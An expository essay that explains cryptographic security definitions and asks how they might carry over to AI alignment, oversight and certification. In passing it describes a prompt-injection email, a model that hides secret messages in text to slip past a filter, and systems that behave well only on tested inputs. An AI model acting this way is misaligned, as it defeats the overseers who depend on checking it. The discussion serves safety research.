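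Impagliazzo and Rudich proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if P = NP. Alice and Bob have an advantage over Eve only through inputs that both of them have asked the oracle about. Eve can imagine plausible computations for Alice, ask the oracle about the inputs they use, and repeat until she has very probably found every input Alice and Bob have in common. So a security proof for key agreement built from a one-way permutation used as a black box would also prove that P ≠ NP. Impagliazzo and Rudich also constructed an oracle relative to which one-way permutations exist and key agreement does not, so no proof that works with every oracle can show that one-way permutations imply key agreement.

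That oracle's world contains generators, shared-key ciphers, signatures and commitments, but not key agreement, oblivious transfer or trapdoor functions, which are easy to invert for anyone who holds a secret. This difference is the evidence behind Impagliazzo's separation of Minicrypt from Cryptomania. *Limits on the Usefulness of Random Oracles*, by Haitner, Omri and Zarosim, extended the result to a wide class of two-party tasks. It showed that, to a large extent, the parties can do securely with a random oracle only the tasks they could already do securely without one.

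Some constructions use the program for f, not just its inputs and outputs. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir designed an identification scheme in which each person publishes f(x) as an identity and proves in zero knowledge that she knows x. The proof turns the steps of computing f into a statement in NP, so an oracle for f would not be enough. Impagliazzo and Rudich knew of no other general construction of this kind, and their theorem does not rule out a similar one for key agreement.

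## Where does the complexity-theoretic language fail cryptographers?

The theorems about generators, signatures and key agreement describe what happens as the security parameter n grows. But a bank encrypts its records with a fixed cipher, such as AES-128, the version of the Advanced Encryption Standard with a 128-bit key, and a fixed cipher has no n. An attacker can always try all 2¹²⁸ keys. Because that number is a constant, the attack counts as polynomial time, although nobody could ever carry it out. In this case and several others, cryptographers had to change the language they took from complexity theory.

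### Security in numbers

Vadhan notes that anyone choosing a key length for real use needs to know an attacker's maximum probability of success for a particular running time, input length and model of computation. In 1994 Mihir Bellare, Joe Kilian and Phillip Rogaway introduced an approach, now called concrete security, that gives such figures. They replaced "polynomial" and "negligible" with a function Adv(t, q), the largest advantage any adversary can get by running for at most t steps and seeing at most q outputs of the scheme. A theorem then bounds this function for a scheme in terms of the same function for its underlying cipher.

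Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000) applied the method to encryption in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, first published in 1997. They say that asking only whether a polynomial-time reduction exists is like asking only whether a problem is in P, which would leave out most of the study of algorithms. They also count an attacker's resources separately, because she can buy more computers to increase t but usually depends on the legitimate users for more ciphertext under their key.

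One popular way to encrypt a long message is cipher block chaining (CBC), in which the sender XORs each block of the message with the previous block of ciphertext and then encrypts the result. Suppose the cipher works on blocks of b bits, and no adversary with the given resources can tell it from a random permutation with advantage above ε. Bellare and colleagues proved that after m blocks the advantage against CBC is at most

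2ε + (m² − m)/2ᵇ.

The second term comes from the chance that two ciphertext blocks match. There are about m²/2 pairs of blocks, and each pair matches with probability about 1/2ᵇ. If two blocks match, the cipher's inputs were the same too. The eavesdropper can see the ciphertext blocks that went into those inputs, so she can cancel them and compute the XOR of two message blocks. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American standard before AES, has 64-bit blocks. After 2²⁰ blocks, or eight megabytes, the term is about one in 17 million. After 2³² blocks, or 34 gigabytes, it is about 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. For a cipher with 128-bit blocks, the term after 2³² blocks is only 2⁻⁶⁴. Bellare and colleagues also gave attacks that match the bound up to a constant, so a better proof could not remove the limit.

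The same accounting separates definitions that the asymptotic theory treats as equivalent. In one version of the security game, the adversary submits a single pair of messages. In another, every query is a pair, and the challenger always encrypts the left message or always encrypts the right. Deriving security in the second game from security in the first loses a factor of q through the hybrid argument, and Bellare and colleagues showed that no reduction can do better. It is therefore better to prove security in the second game directly.

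Every such calculation rests on a conjecture about the cipher. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) sets out the usual argument for the security of a message authentication code built from AES. Such a code attaches a short tag to each message so that the receiver can detect changes. The argument starts from the conjecture that an attacker limited to 2¹⁰⁰ bit operations and 2⁵⁰ outputs cannot tell AES from a random permutation with advantage above 2⁻²¹. The 1994 theorem adds a term for coincidences, here 2⁻²⁷, so the same attacker cannot break the code with advantage above 2⁻²⁰. The conjecture is about AES rather than the code itself because cryptanalysts can study AES intensively, but cannot do the same for each of the hundreds of schemes that people build from it.

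### Programs that exist but nobody can write

A definition that covers every algorithm within some limit also covers algorithms that nobody will ever find. This is a problem for hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short string, such as 256 bits. People usually sign a message's hash instead of the message itself, so it must be infeasible to find a collision, meaning two messages with the same hash. Otherwise an attacker could get a signature on a harmless message and attach it to a harmful one.

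A hash function with 256-bit output has only 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, but there are 2²⁵⁷ − 1 strings of at most 256 bits, so two of those strings must collide. A program that contains both strings and prints them is short and fast. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that the claim "no efficient algorithm outputs a collision" is therefore false for every such function. Calling a hash function collision-resistant means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding a collision, which is a claim about human knowledge.

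Theorists traditionally avoided the problem by defining a whole family of hash functions. The adversary receives a random public key that identifies one function in the family and must find a collision in it. No short program can store a collision for each of 2¹²⁸ functions. But SHA-1, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published, is a single function. Its computation starts from a 160-bit constant, which one could call a key, but Rogaway objects that NIST never claimed to have picked the constant at random, and it does not look random.

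Rogaway's solution is for theorems to give explicit code that turns an attack on a scheme into an attack on one of its components. Suppose a scheme signs a message by hashing it and signing the hash with an inner signature scheme. A forger sees signatures on some messages, then produces a valid signature on a new one. If the new message has the same hash as an earlier one, the two are a collision. Otherwise, the forger has signed a hash that the signer never signed, which breaks the inner scheme. A few lines of code can run the forger, check which case occurred, and print the collision or the forged signature. With that code, anyone who knows how to forge signatures also knows how to find a collision or break the inner scheme. A theorem stating only that a successful forger implies the existence of a collision-finder would be true of any scheme, however bad, because a collision-finder always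 exists.

In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published a collision in SHA-1. A program that prints this collision had existed, in the mathematical sense, since NIST defined the function. Before 2017, users could have concluded from a theorem in Rogaway's form that a forger who attacked only through the hash function would have to know something nobody had published.

In the asymptotic theory, the problem also disappears if the adversary must be a single program for all output lengths, because a finite program can't store a collision for every length. It returns if the adversary is non-uniform, like Goldwasser and Micali's circuits, and can be a different program for each length. At a fixed length, the adversary can always be chosen to suit that length.

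Bernstein and Lange showed how much a non-uniform adversary can gain. One example is P-256, an elliptic curve that NIST standardised for public-key cryptography. The curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points, which one can add together. A user's private key is a number k, and her public key is the point Q = kP, where P is a fixed public point. The standard attack finds k after about 2¹²⁸ additions.

A table prepared in advance makes a faster attack possible:

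1. Start at a known multiple of P and repeatedly add other known multiples of P, using a fixed rule that depends only on the current point.
2. Stop at a point of a special form, such as one whose first coordinate ends in 86 zeros, and store it along with its multiple.
3. Repeat until the table has about 2⁸⁶ entries, which takes around 2¹⁷⁰ additions.
4. To attack a public key Q, start at Q plus a known multiple of P and follow the same rule.

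Since 2⁸⁶ × 2¹⁷⁰ = 2²⁵⁶, a walk of about 2⁸⁶ steps from Q has a fair chance of reaching a point that an earlier walk visited. From there the two walks take the same steps and stop at the same stored point. The attacker then knows that Q plus one known multiple of P equals another known multiple of P, so she can subtract to find k.

The last step takes only about 2⁸⁶ additions. A billion computers each doing a billion additions a second would need about 5 × 10²⁵ years to build the table. But the standard definitions count only the adversary's running time and the length of its program, and the finished table is part of the program. Bernstein and Lange found similar attacks on AES-128 that take about 2⁸⁵ steps, so under the standard definitions the published conjectures about these systems are false. The fault is in how the definitions decide which attacks are feasible. Bernstein and Lange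 emphasise that users have nothing to worry about, because nobody can build the tables.

They recommend measuring an attack's cost as chip area multiplied by running time, and counting only attacks that an attacker can construct. A chip that stores 2⁸⁶ entries is so large that the attack costs about 2¹²⁸, the same as without a table, even if the chip uses all that area to run many walks at once. They advise against requiring uniform adversaries, because a definition that covers only infinite families of ciphers no longer applies to AES.

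Bernstein and Lange began this work after Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes objected in 2012 to Bellare's proof for NMAC, an authentication code made from a hash function. The proof showed that if a fast attack on NMAC exists, so does a fast attack on the function inside it, but it did not give a fast way to find the second attack from the first. Somebody might therefore discover how to break NMAC while nobody could find the corresponding attack on the function.

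### What the game leaves out

In a security game, the adversary sees only what the rules give it, such as a public key and some ciphertexts. Real attackers can observe more. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that they can recover a private key by measuring how long a computer takes to use it.

To decrypt an RSA ciphertext c, the receiver raises it to a secret power d modulo N. A simple program goes through the bits of d from left to right, squaring the running result for each bit and also multiplying by c if the bit is 1. The time each multiplication takes depends on the numbers. An attacker who already knows the first few bits of d can work out the running result for any ciphertext. She assumes that the next bit is 1 and calculates which ciphertexts would make the extra multiplication slow. If decryption takes longer on average for those ciphertexts, the bit is probably 1. She then moves on to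 the next bit.

No proof about RSA's mathematics rules this out, because the game doesn't model how long the challenger takes to answer. Programmers can write code whose running time does not depend on the key. They can also, as Kocher suggested, disguise each ciphertext with a random number before decrypting it, so the attacker cannot predict the running result. Theorists have also changed the game. In 2004 Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin proposed a model in which the adversary receives physical measurements of the computation.

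SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote computers, had a similar gap between the game and the software. In 2002 Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre found a weakness in its encryption, proposed repairs and proved the repaired versions secure. In their game, the receiver gets a complete ciphertext and returns either a message or an error. A real SSH receiver gets a stream of bytes and must work out where each packet ends. The first 32 bits of a packet encrypt its length, so the receiver decrypts those first, waits for that many bytes, and only then checks the authentication tag.

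Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson used this in 2009. Their attacker copies a block of ciphertext from earlier traffic and sends it as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts it and treats the first 32 bits as a length. The attacker then sends one byte at a time until the receiver reports that the tag is wrong. She learns the length from the number of bytes she has sent, which gives her 32 bits of the decrypted block. Because she knows the ciphertext blocks involved, she can correct for the chaining in CBC and recover 32 bits of the original message. OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH, rejected most implausible lengths immediately, so the attack worked only about once in 262,000 attempts.

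The 2002 proof does not cover this attack, because a receiver in its game never acts on part of a ciphertext. In 2010 Paterson and Watson wrote a new game in which the adversary can deliver ciphertext in pieces, and proved that SSH is secure in that game if it uses a different encryption mode, counter mode.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Even if a game matches reality, the proof still depends on an unproved assumption. In *Another look at "provable security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) criticised several typical "provable security" results. They wrote that the formal argument agrees with common sense in some cases, but that in others there are convincing intuitive reasons to reject the conclusion it suggests. They argued that theorems and proofs often have limited relevance to the security of public-key systems, and that papers in this style are frequently confusing and misleading.

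Replying in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) called these claims "utterly wrong", though he also disliked the phrase "provable security". He argued that in a discipline that requires proof, the word "provable" adds nothing to "secure" and may mislead people. His main argument was that some assumptions are easier to judge than others. Almost everyone has met processes that seem hard to reverse, so one-way functions are plausible. Zero-knowledge proofs for hard problems lack this intuitive support, and the reason to believe in them is that they follow from one-way functions.

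Koblitz and Menezes were also uneasy about the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption. It states that, given gᵃ and gᵇ for random secret exponents a and b, no efficient algorithm can tell gᵃᵇ from a random power of g. The assumption is false in ordinary arithmetic modulo a prime, where a power reveals whether its exponent is odd or even, as in Goldwasser and Micali's example. An observer can check whether the exponent of the third number has the same parity as ab. It always does for gᵃᵇ, but only half the time for a random power. Cryptographers therefore use the assumption in other number systems, where this test does not work. Goldreich was not concerned that the assumption fails in related systems, since factoring whole numbers seems hard even though factoring polynomials is easy. He worried that the decisional assumption is less simple, and so harder to evaluate, than the assumption that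 computing gᵃᵇ is hard.

Goldreich also disagreed with Koblitz and Menezes about proofs in the random oracle model, which replace a hash function with an imaginary random function that everyone can consult. By Goldreich's account, Koblitz and Menezes were willing to trust a scheme with a real hash function once such a proof existed. Goldreich answered that nobody can say which property of the random function the proof uses, so nobody can check that the real function has it. He thought the model was a good sanity check, but wanted to abolish it because too many people mistake it for the real thing.

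Goldreich blamed the failures of past schemes on their definitions. Some authors had required only that an attacker be unable to find the key. A "cipher" that ignores its key and sends the message unchanged provably meets that requirement, but the proof is useless. Abandoning proofs would not help. The SSH attack supports his view, since it succeeded by doing something the game did not allow. But it also supports Koblitz and Menezes's complaint about misleading language, because an administrator who reads that a protocol is "provably secure" is unlikely to ask whether the proof covers packets that arrive in pieces. Their objection to the NMAC proof was also correct, and it led Bernstein and Lange to examine the standard definitions. Bernstein and Lange concluded that most of the proofs will work with better definitions, though some theorems may have to be dropped.

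Goldreich conceded that some researchers had made a fetish of polynomial time, which he considered a useful convention. He regretted that this led them to ignore how much security a reduction loses, which matters to practitioners.

### Zero knowledge without a simulator

Cryptographers have also rewritten definitions to get around impossibility theorems. In 1994 Goldreich and Yair Oren proved that a zero-knowledge proof for hard problems cannot consist of a single message if the verifier never accepts a false statement. Zero knowledge requires a simulator that works from the statement alone, so if such a proof existed, one could run the simulator on any statement and give the result to the verifier. She would accept if the statement were true, because she cannot tell the result from a real proof, and reject if it were false, because she never accepts a false statement. This procedure would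 quickly decide whether the statement is true, so the problem could not have been hard.

Ilango's *Gödel in Cryptography* (2025) avoids the theorem by weakening the definition. It replaces the requirement that a simulator exist with the requirement that nobody can efficiently prove that none exists. More exactly, in a fixed system of logical proof, such as the standard axioms of mathematics, the length of the shortest proof that no simulator exists for security parameter λ must grow faster than any polynomial in λ.

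His construction uses a sequence of formulas that have no solution, though the chosen system has no short proof of this. To show that a formula φ is satisfiable, the prover takes the formula ψ for the current λ and sends a one-message proof that either φ or ψ is satisfiable. The proof does not reveal which formula the prover has a solution to. Since ψ has no solution, φ must have one, so the verifier never accepts a false statement. But if ψ did have a solution, anyone who held it could produce the same kind of proof without knowing a solution to φ, and so would be a simulator. A proof that there is no simulator would therefore also show that ψ has no solution, and the chosen system has no short proof of that.

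This weaker property still rules out many attacks. Suppose the logical system has a short proof that a particular fast attack would fail if a simulator existed. If the attack succeeded, a record of its success would complete a short proof that there is no simulator. The property rules out such a proof, so the attack must fail. Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* (2026) compares this to a lock that is not secure, but that nobody can prove insecure, because anyone who opened it would have such a proof.

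Ilango's result depends on three unproved assumptions. The first is that randomness gives polynomial-time algorithms no extra power to solve problems, and the second is that one-message proofs can hide which solution the prover used. The third, which Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák conjectured in 1989, is that no system of logical proof is optimal. An optimal system's proofs would never be much longer than those of any other system. The new definition guarantees security only against attacks that one can state as a game, and a verifier can also convince other people by showing them the proof. Ilango considers this a mild drawback. The cryptographer Amit Sahai told Quanta Magazine that it is hard to think of a real situation in which the weaker guarantee would not be enough.

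Complexity theory can show what follows from a definition, but not whether it is the definition users need. Koblitz and Menezes (2011), in *Another Look at Security Definitions*, found "a surprising amount of uncertainty" about which definitions are right, and argued that even elegant ones omit many kinds of attack. But because the definitions are exact, people can find and correct mistakes in them. Albrecht, Paterson and Watson identified a step that a real SSH receiver performs but the receiver in the game does not, and Paterson and Watson then added it to the game.

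## What would play the same roles in alignment, and which are unfilled?

To define security, cryptographers need a class of opponents, a rule for deciding whether an opponent has won, and a failure rate low enough that failure stays unlikely over many attempts. To prove that a scheme is secure, they also need hard problems and reductions that connect the scheme to one of them. Complexity theory provided all of these except the rule for winning. Alignment researchers have partial versions of each.

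| Role | In cryptography | What alignment has | What alignment lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm | The same class, for outsiders who attack an AI system | A class that fits the AI system itself, if its own aims may be wrong |
| Rule for who has won | The adversary's guess matches the challenger's coin | Rules for narrow tasks, such as sorting a list | A rule for whether a system did what people intended |
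| Failure threshold | A negligible function of the security parameter | Failure rates measured on finite tests | A parameter that designers can raise to make failures as rare as they like |
| Source of hardness | One-way functions | Theorems showing that AI systems are hard to check | A hard problem that a system would have to solve in order to misbehave |
| Reductions | Turn an attack on a scheme into a solution of the hard problem | Arguments that one alignment problem is at least as hard as another | A chain of reductions that ends in a well-tested assumption |

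Some attacks on AI systems fit cryptography's model of an adversary well. For example, a thief might hide instructions in an email to make an AI assistant forward the user's bank details. The thief is a polynomial-time adversary, and a definition can cover every method she might try.

The picture fits less well when the danger comes from the system itself. A trained model is a single program, not a class of them. One could require a training method to be safe whichever program it produces, as long as that program scores well on the training examples. But some programs behave well on every example and badly on everything else, so no method that relies on scores alone would qualify. Excluding those programs would require a theory of which programs training tends to produce. Supervisors also lack an advantage that the honest receiver has in the encryption game, where her key lets her decrypt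 quickly, which the adversary cannot do. People who supervise an AI system have no equivalent of that key, and the system may be better at the task than they are.

The designer of a cipher can make an attacker's success as rare as she likes by lengthening the key. AI developers have no such parameter, so they estimate failure rates by testing. A system that passes 10,000 independent tests could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, because a system with that rate would pass them all about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, it would fail about 300,000 times in a billion tasks. Polynomially many tests can only rule out failure rates above one over a polynomial, so testing alone can't show that a rate is negligible. Failures can also be correlated. A sender encrypts each message with fresh randomness, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that misleads one copy will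 probably mislead the others.

Hardness protects the honest users of a cipher, but most of the known hardness results in alignment hinder the people doing the checking. Ordinary cryptography can stop an AI system from reading encrypted files or forging a signature, but it cannot stop the system from misusing its authorized access.

Alignment researchers use reductions informally. Adam Shimi, who has written about how the field produces knowledge, gives an example based on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people want once someone optimises hard for it. Critics object that the law assumes people have fixed values. Shimi answers that aiming at changing values is at least as hard as aiming at fixed ones, so if the fixed case is hard, the changing case is too. He concedes that people dispute whether the changing case really is harder. Karp used reductions in the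 same way, to show that more and more problems were hard. To show that a system is safe, a researcher would need a chain of reductions ending in a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve.

### Who decides whether the system did what people wanted?

In the encryption game, the challenger flips the coin, so it can check whether the adversary guessed right. In other games, the challenger checks a forged signature by running the verification algorithm, or a collision by hashing both messages. People can therefore agree on whether the adversary won even if they disagree about why privacy matters.

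Suppose instead that a user asks an AI system for a fair summary of a contract. A program could check the summary's length, or whether every name in it also appears in the contract, but nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether the summary leaves out the clause this user would have cared about most. A person could judge the summary, but then the system wins whenever the judge approves, even by mistake. This problem is smaller for tasks such as sorting, playing chess or writing a proof in a formal language, where a short program can check everything the user wanted.

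A rule can be useful without being computable. Semantic security, for example, covers even facts about a message that no algorithm can compute. Alignment lacks something more basic, a mathematical object for the word "intended" to refer to. Cryptography already had such an object for "message", a string of bits, before anyone defined secrecy.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. If it buys apples because it believes the operator likes them, when she prefers oranges, it is aligned but mistaken. Christiano called this definition extremely imprecise. He said it was unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system, and that "what the operator wants" was even more of a problem. He expected a more precise concept to lie behind the definition, but thought it might become clear only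 after significant progress.

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research programme on the mathematics of intelligent agents, objected that a system's alignment in this sense depends on how someone interprets its algorithm. Suppose a system infers a user's goals from her behaviour, but pursues the wrong ones because it makes false assumptions about how people act. One could say that it is trying to help her and has made a mistake, or that it is optimising for something unrelated to what she wants. Rohin Shah, who defended Christiano's definition, thought this system would not be aligned, but admitted the boundary was fuzzy. By contrast, everyone who reads the record of a security game reaches the same verdict.

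Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whom OpenAI recruited in 2022 to work on alignment, ran into the same difficulty. The team hoped to use theorems about interactive proofs to show how a weak but trustworthy verifier might force a powerful, untrustworthy AI to tell the truth. But these theorems apply only to mathematical statements, and Aaronson suggested that turning "this AI will do what I want" into such a statement might be 90 percent of the problem.

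### A security game for AI systems

Cryptographers can still write a security game for AI if they leave the rule for winning unspecified. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system by two kinds of algorithm. LEARN takes a collection of data and produces a model, possibly over several rounds. INFER takes the model, a prompt and some context (such as the developer's instructions or a retrieved document) and produces a result. A predicate φ, a yes-or-no function, determines whether the result is acceptable for that prompt and context.

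Their definition of completeness covers behaviour when nobody is attacking. After training, an algorithm B that can read the data source but not the model writes a prompt and a context, and the system responds. The system is p-complete if, for every probabilistic polynomial-time B, φ accepts the result with probability at least p. In the security game, an adversary may also have other powers, such as seeing the model, querying it or changing the training data. She wins if φ rejects the result. Her advantage is the amount by which her probability of winning exceeds 1 − p, the failure rate that completeness already allows. If p is 0.95 and no efficient adversary has an advantage above 0.01, then none can make the system fail more than 6 percent of the time.

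A p-complete system has to succeed with probability p on every question, including very unusual ones, because B may be a program that always asks the same question. B may also multiply two large random primes and ask for the factors. If φ accepts only the correct factors, no efficient system can be complete for any sizeable p unless factoring is easy. So φ has to accept "I don't know" as an answer to that question. But if φ accepts it for every question, a system that always says "I don't know" is complete. Whoever writes φ would therefore have to know which questions the system should be able to answer.

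Both definitions therefore depend on φ for their content, and if φ accepts everything, every system is complete and secure. Villa and colleagues take φ as given. They write that for a general-purpose system neither correctness nor usefulness can be defined by an algorithm. If a user asks about her next meeting and the system says it is the one after her current meeting, the answer is correct but useless. They also point out that φ depends on whoever sets the system's objectives. If a developer wants its system to say that elephants can fly, the system meets its objectives by saying so.

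The security game has a second predicate, ψ, which rules out trivial wins. For example, an adversary who controls the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly and then ask it whether they can. Encryption games that let the adversary ask for decryptions have a similar problem, which cryptographers solve by forbidding her to ask about the one ciphertext whose contents she has to guess. For AI systems, Villa and colleagues propose that ψ should depend on how the adversary changed the training data and on the final prompt, context and result. Specifying which changes make a wrong answer trivial is much harder than forbidding one ciphertext.

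Some theorems hold for any φ. Suppose φ requires answers to be helpful and harmless. Villa and colleagues combine a "creative" system, which proposes answers, with a "boring" one, which only accepts or rejects them. They state that if both systems are complete and secure, so is the combination, and they sketch a proof. A bad answer reaches the user only if the creative system fails its own requirement or the boring one wrongly accepts an answer. If each failure happens at most 1 percent of the time, bad answers get through at most 2 percent of the time.

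Completeness does not carry over so easily. A creative system that only has to be helpful might give answers that are all both helpful and harmful. A perfect filter would reject them all, and the user would get nothing. The combination is therefore complete only if φ accepts an empty answer or the creative system is usually harmless, and the theorem as stated includes neither condition. Like a cryptographic reduction, the theorem does turn an attack on the whole into an attack on one of its parts. But nobody has reduced the security of either part to a problem that researchers have studied for decades, like factoring.

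If φ were easy to compute, a filter could run it on each answer. Villa and colleagues discuss an earlier theorem that no efficient filter can catch every harmful answer, and note that it assumes the filter has no access to the judge of what is harmful. The proof uses a malicious model that hides a secret message in innocent-looking text, where the judge can detect it but the filter cannot. Villa and colleagues think their completeness requirement already excludes such a model.

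Villa and colleagues also found that one cryptographic requirement, privacy, conflicts with learning. Privacy is defined by a game in which the adversary picks all but one of the training examples and two candidates for the last one. The challenger trains a model with one of the candidates, and the adversary has to guess which. They show that a system secure in this game cannot learn to tell cats from dogs. The explanation is a hybrid argument that starts with n correctly labelled pictures and switches their labels one at a time. Security means each switch has a negligible effect on the model, so all n together also have a negligible effect, and the model behaves almost the same whether its labels were right or wrong.

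Learning needs many small influences to add up, which they can't do if each is bounded by a negligible function. Under a looser limit, a million examples that can each shift the model's answers by one part in 10,000 can together change them completely. A definition for AI systems therefore needs a different threshold in places.

### Cryptographic goals that were vague at first

Cryptographers have turned vague goals into definitions, first for secrecy and then for zero knowledge. Before 1985, a proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true would have sounded about as hard to define as an AI that does what its user intends. This history is a good reason not to assume the missing rule is impossible to write.

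Both definitions compare the real system with something harmless, and the same approach might work for AI. A definition could require that no efficient observer can distinguish a system's answers from those of a trusted person who has had a day to think.

Kosoy sketched an argument like this in her discussion with Shah. Suppose a theorem shows that a certain training method can teach a neural network any function in some class. Suppose a person thinking for a day computes a function in that class, and that this function is safe in some formal sense. Then a network trained to imitate the person is safe. She called the example trivial except for the theorem about networks. The argument is useful because it only requires assuming that one reference is safe, so nobody has to write a φ that covers every possible answer.

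But the comparison limits what the system can do. That limit suits zero knowledge, which is meant to ensure that the verifier gains nothing beyond the truth of the statement. An AI system that nobody can tell from a person with a day to think may be faster and cheaper than the person, but its answers are no better, and people also want AI systems to solve problems that such a person could not.

The person may not be a safe reference either. Wei Dai, who took part in the same debate, compared a human being to a badly designed AI that has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. Shah objected instead that applying the argument to a real network requires assuming that a person's thinking belongs to the class of functions the network can learn. He expected to find assumptions like this implausible.

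### Can anyone certify that a system is aligned?

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that even with a mathematical definition of alignment, nobody could reliably check whether a system meets it. Agarwal assumes a function A* that scores every system between 0 and 1, and a system counts as aligned if its score is high enough. A verifier takes a system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". It is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time is polynomial in the size of the system. Agarwal claims that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three.

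The first assumption is that the systems are varied enough to express any computable function on bounded inputs. The strongest result also requires that some of them can simulate any computer. The second assumption is that alignment depends on behaviour over all inputs, so that for any finite set of tests there are two systems that behave identically on the tests but only one of them is aligned.

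The first theorem is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. It builds on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking whether a common type of neural network satisfies simple conditions across a region of inputs is NP-complete. For systems that can simulate any computer, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what an arbitrary program computes. Agarwal notes that language models with fixed limits on memory and input length are not such systems, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

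The second theorem is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. Agarwal illustrates it with a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. Suppose the classifier is aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same answers from both. To be sound, it has to reject both, including the aligned one.

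This second argument works only if the verifier sees only outputs. Agarwal's definition gives it the whole system, and a verifier that can read the threshold can compare it with 0.05 in one step. The first theorem applies to verifiers that can read every number in a network, but Agarwal states it for every non-trivial property, which is too broad. For example, "outputs 1 when the input is 0" is non-trivial, and anyone can check it by running the network once. The hardness result concerns conditions over a whole region of inputs, and even there it is worst-case hardness, so it might not hold for the networks that developers train.

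None of this rules out definitions of the cryptographic kind. If one-way functions exist, Rice's theorem also implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program computes one. Cryptographers have never needed such an algorithm, because they design a particular cipher and prove a theorem about it. The proof does not have to cover other secure ciphers, so in Agarwal's terms, they give up completeness.

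Agarwal treats giving up completeness as certifying a system on only part of its inputs, and tested this on a small trained network. A sound method certified the network on up to 49 percent of the region where it was supposed to be safe, but could not reach a verdict on 64 percent or more. A method can also reject some good systems and certify others on every input. For example, the proof that a sorting program works covers every possible list. Similarly, if a program takes a number from an untrusted model and changes anything above 10 to 10, a reader can see from one line of code that its output never exceeds 10, whatever the model does.

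A definition could also allow some inputs that cause misbehaviour, as long as no efficient adversary can find one. Goldwasser and Micali's definition similarly allows messages whose encryptions are easy to recognise, as long as no efficient adversary can find those messages. A reduction might show that inputs that cause misbehaviour are infeasible to find. Testing cannot show this, just as passing a list of statistical tests does not show that a generator is pseudorandom.

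Agarwal's argument is more of a problem for developers who train a model first and try to certify it afterwards. A cryptographer can choose a cipher that suits the proof, but a developer has no particular reason to expect training to produce a system that a sound method can certify. Agarwal's remaining option is to give up soundness and accept a small probability of approving a misaligned system. Measuring that probability would require comparing the approvals with the true value of A*, which Agarwal acknowledges nobody has.

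### Does alignment need a foundation like this?

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, hopes that theory can play a role in alignment similar to its role in cryptography. A proof that a design is aligned would replace informal steps, any of which might hide an error, with a list of assumptions that people can examine. It would not bring certainty, since people would still have to check that the assumptions hold in the actual AI system, just as a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. Kosoy expects this checking to require knowledge from fields such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. She also argues that without a theory, researchers cannot be confident that experimental results will carry over to larger systems or new situations.

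Shah doubted that anyone could find assumptions that hold. He imagined an engineer who assumes that the force on a bridge will never exceed some limit and proves that the bridge is safe, but the bridge collapses because of resonance. Kosoy answered that if the proof covers every force below the limit, it covers resonance too. Shah explained that the engineer had set the limit too low because she had considered wind and cars but not resonance.

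The SSH protocol had the same problem, and cryptographers corrected the game only after finding an attack. Kosoy thinks trial and error would be too dangerous with a superintelligent AI. If so, researchers would have to find any mistake in their definition before a real attack exposed it.

Shah did not object to theory in general. He pointed out that programmers rarely prove their code correct and still do well on new problems. He said he would reconsider if he saw a mathematical definition that really captured safety without shifting the difficulty onto another undefined idea. He would also be persuaded by a program he could trust to judge AI systems, even if it sometimes called a safe system unsafe. He was therefore asking for a usable φ but not for completeness, which Agarwal's trilemma would put out of reach.

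The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is more optimistic that someone will find the right concepts. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, gives entropy as a precedent. Entropy made information theory much more tractable, and the institute suspects that formalising some intuitive concepts in AI security would do the same for that field. Shannon had to create the concept of entropy, whereas Goldwasser and Micali could borrow most of theirs, but he started from probabilities of messages, which were already mathematical.

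UK AISI also expects that many of the gaps in current approaches to alignment can become well-defined problems within existing fields. The 60 projects it selected for funding cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among others. Shimi also argued that researchers should borrow ways of producing knowledge from wherever they could, including theoretical computer science, because they could not test solutions directly on human-level AI that did not yet exist.

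Asked which parts of theoretical computer science would be most useful for alignment, Christiano said that learning theory seemed the most relevant. He also recommended cryptography, online algorithms and algorithmic game theory, mainly as practice in designing and analysing algorithms when the definitions are still fuzzy, though he thought this would bring much less benefit for the effort.

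## Can complexity theory itself define safe oversight of AI?

Complexity theorists have long studied how a weak party can check a strong one that it does not trust. In an interactive proof, such as the protocol for showing that 6 is not a square modulo 77, the prover may have unlimited computing power but the verifier has only polynomial time. Under the definition in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021), the verifier must, except with negligible probability, accept a true statement from an honest prover and reject a false one whatever the prover does.

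A verifier can check far more this way than she could work out alone. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves. People supervising an AI system that is better than they are at its task are in a similar position to the verifier.

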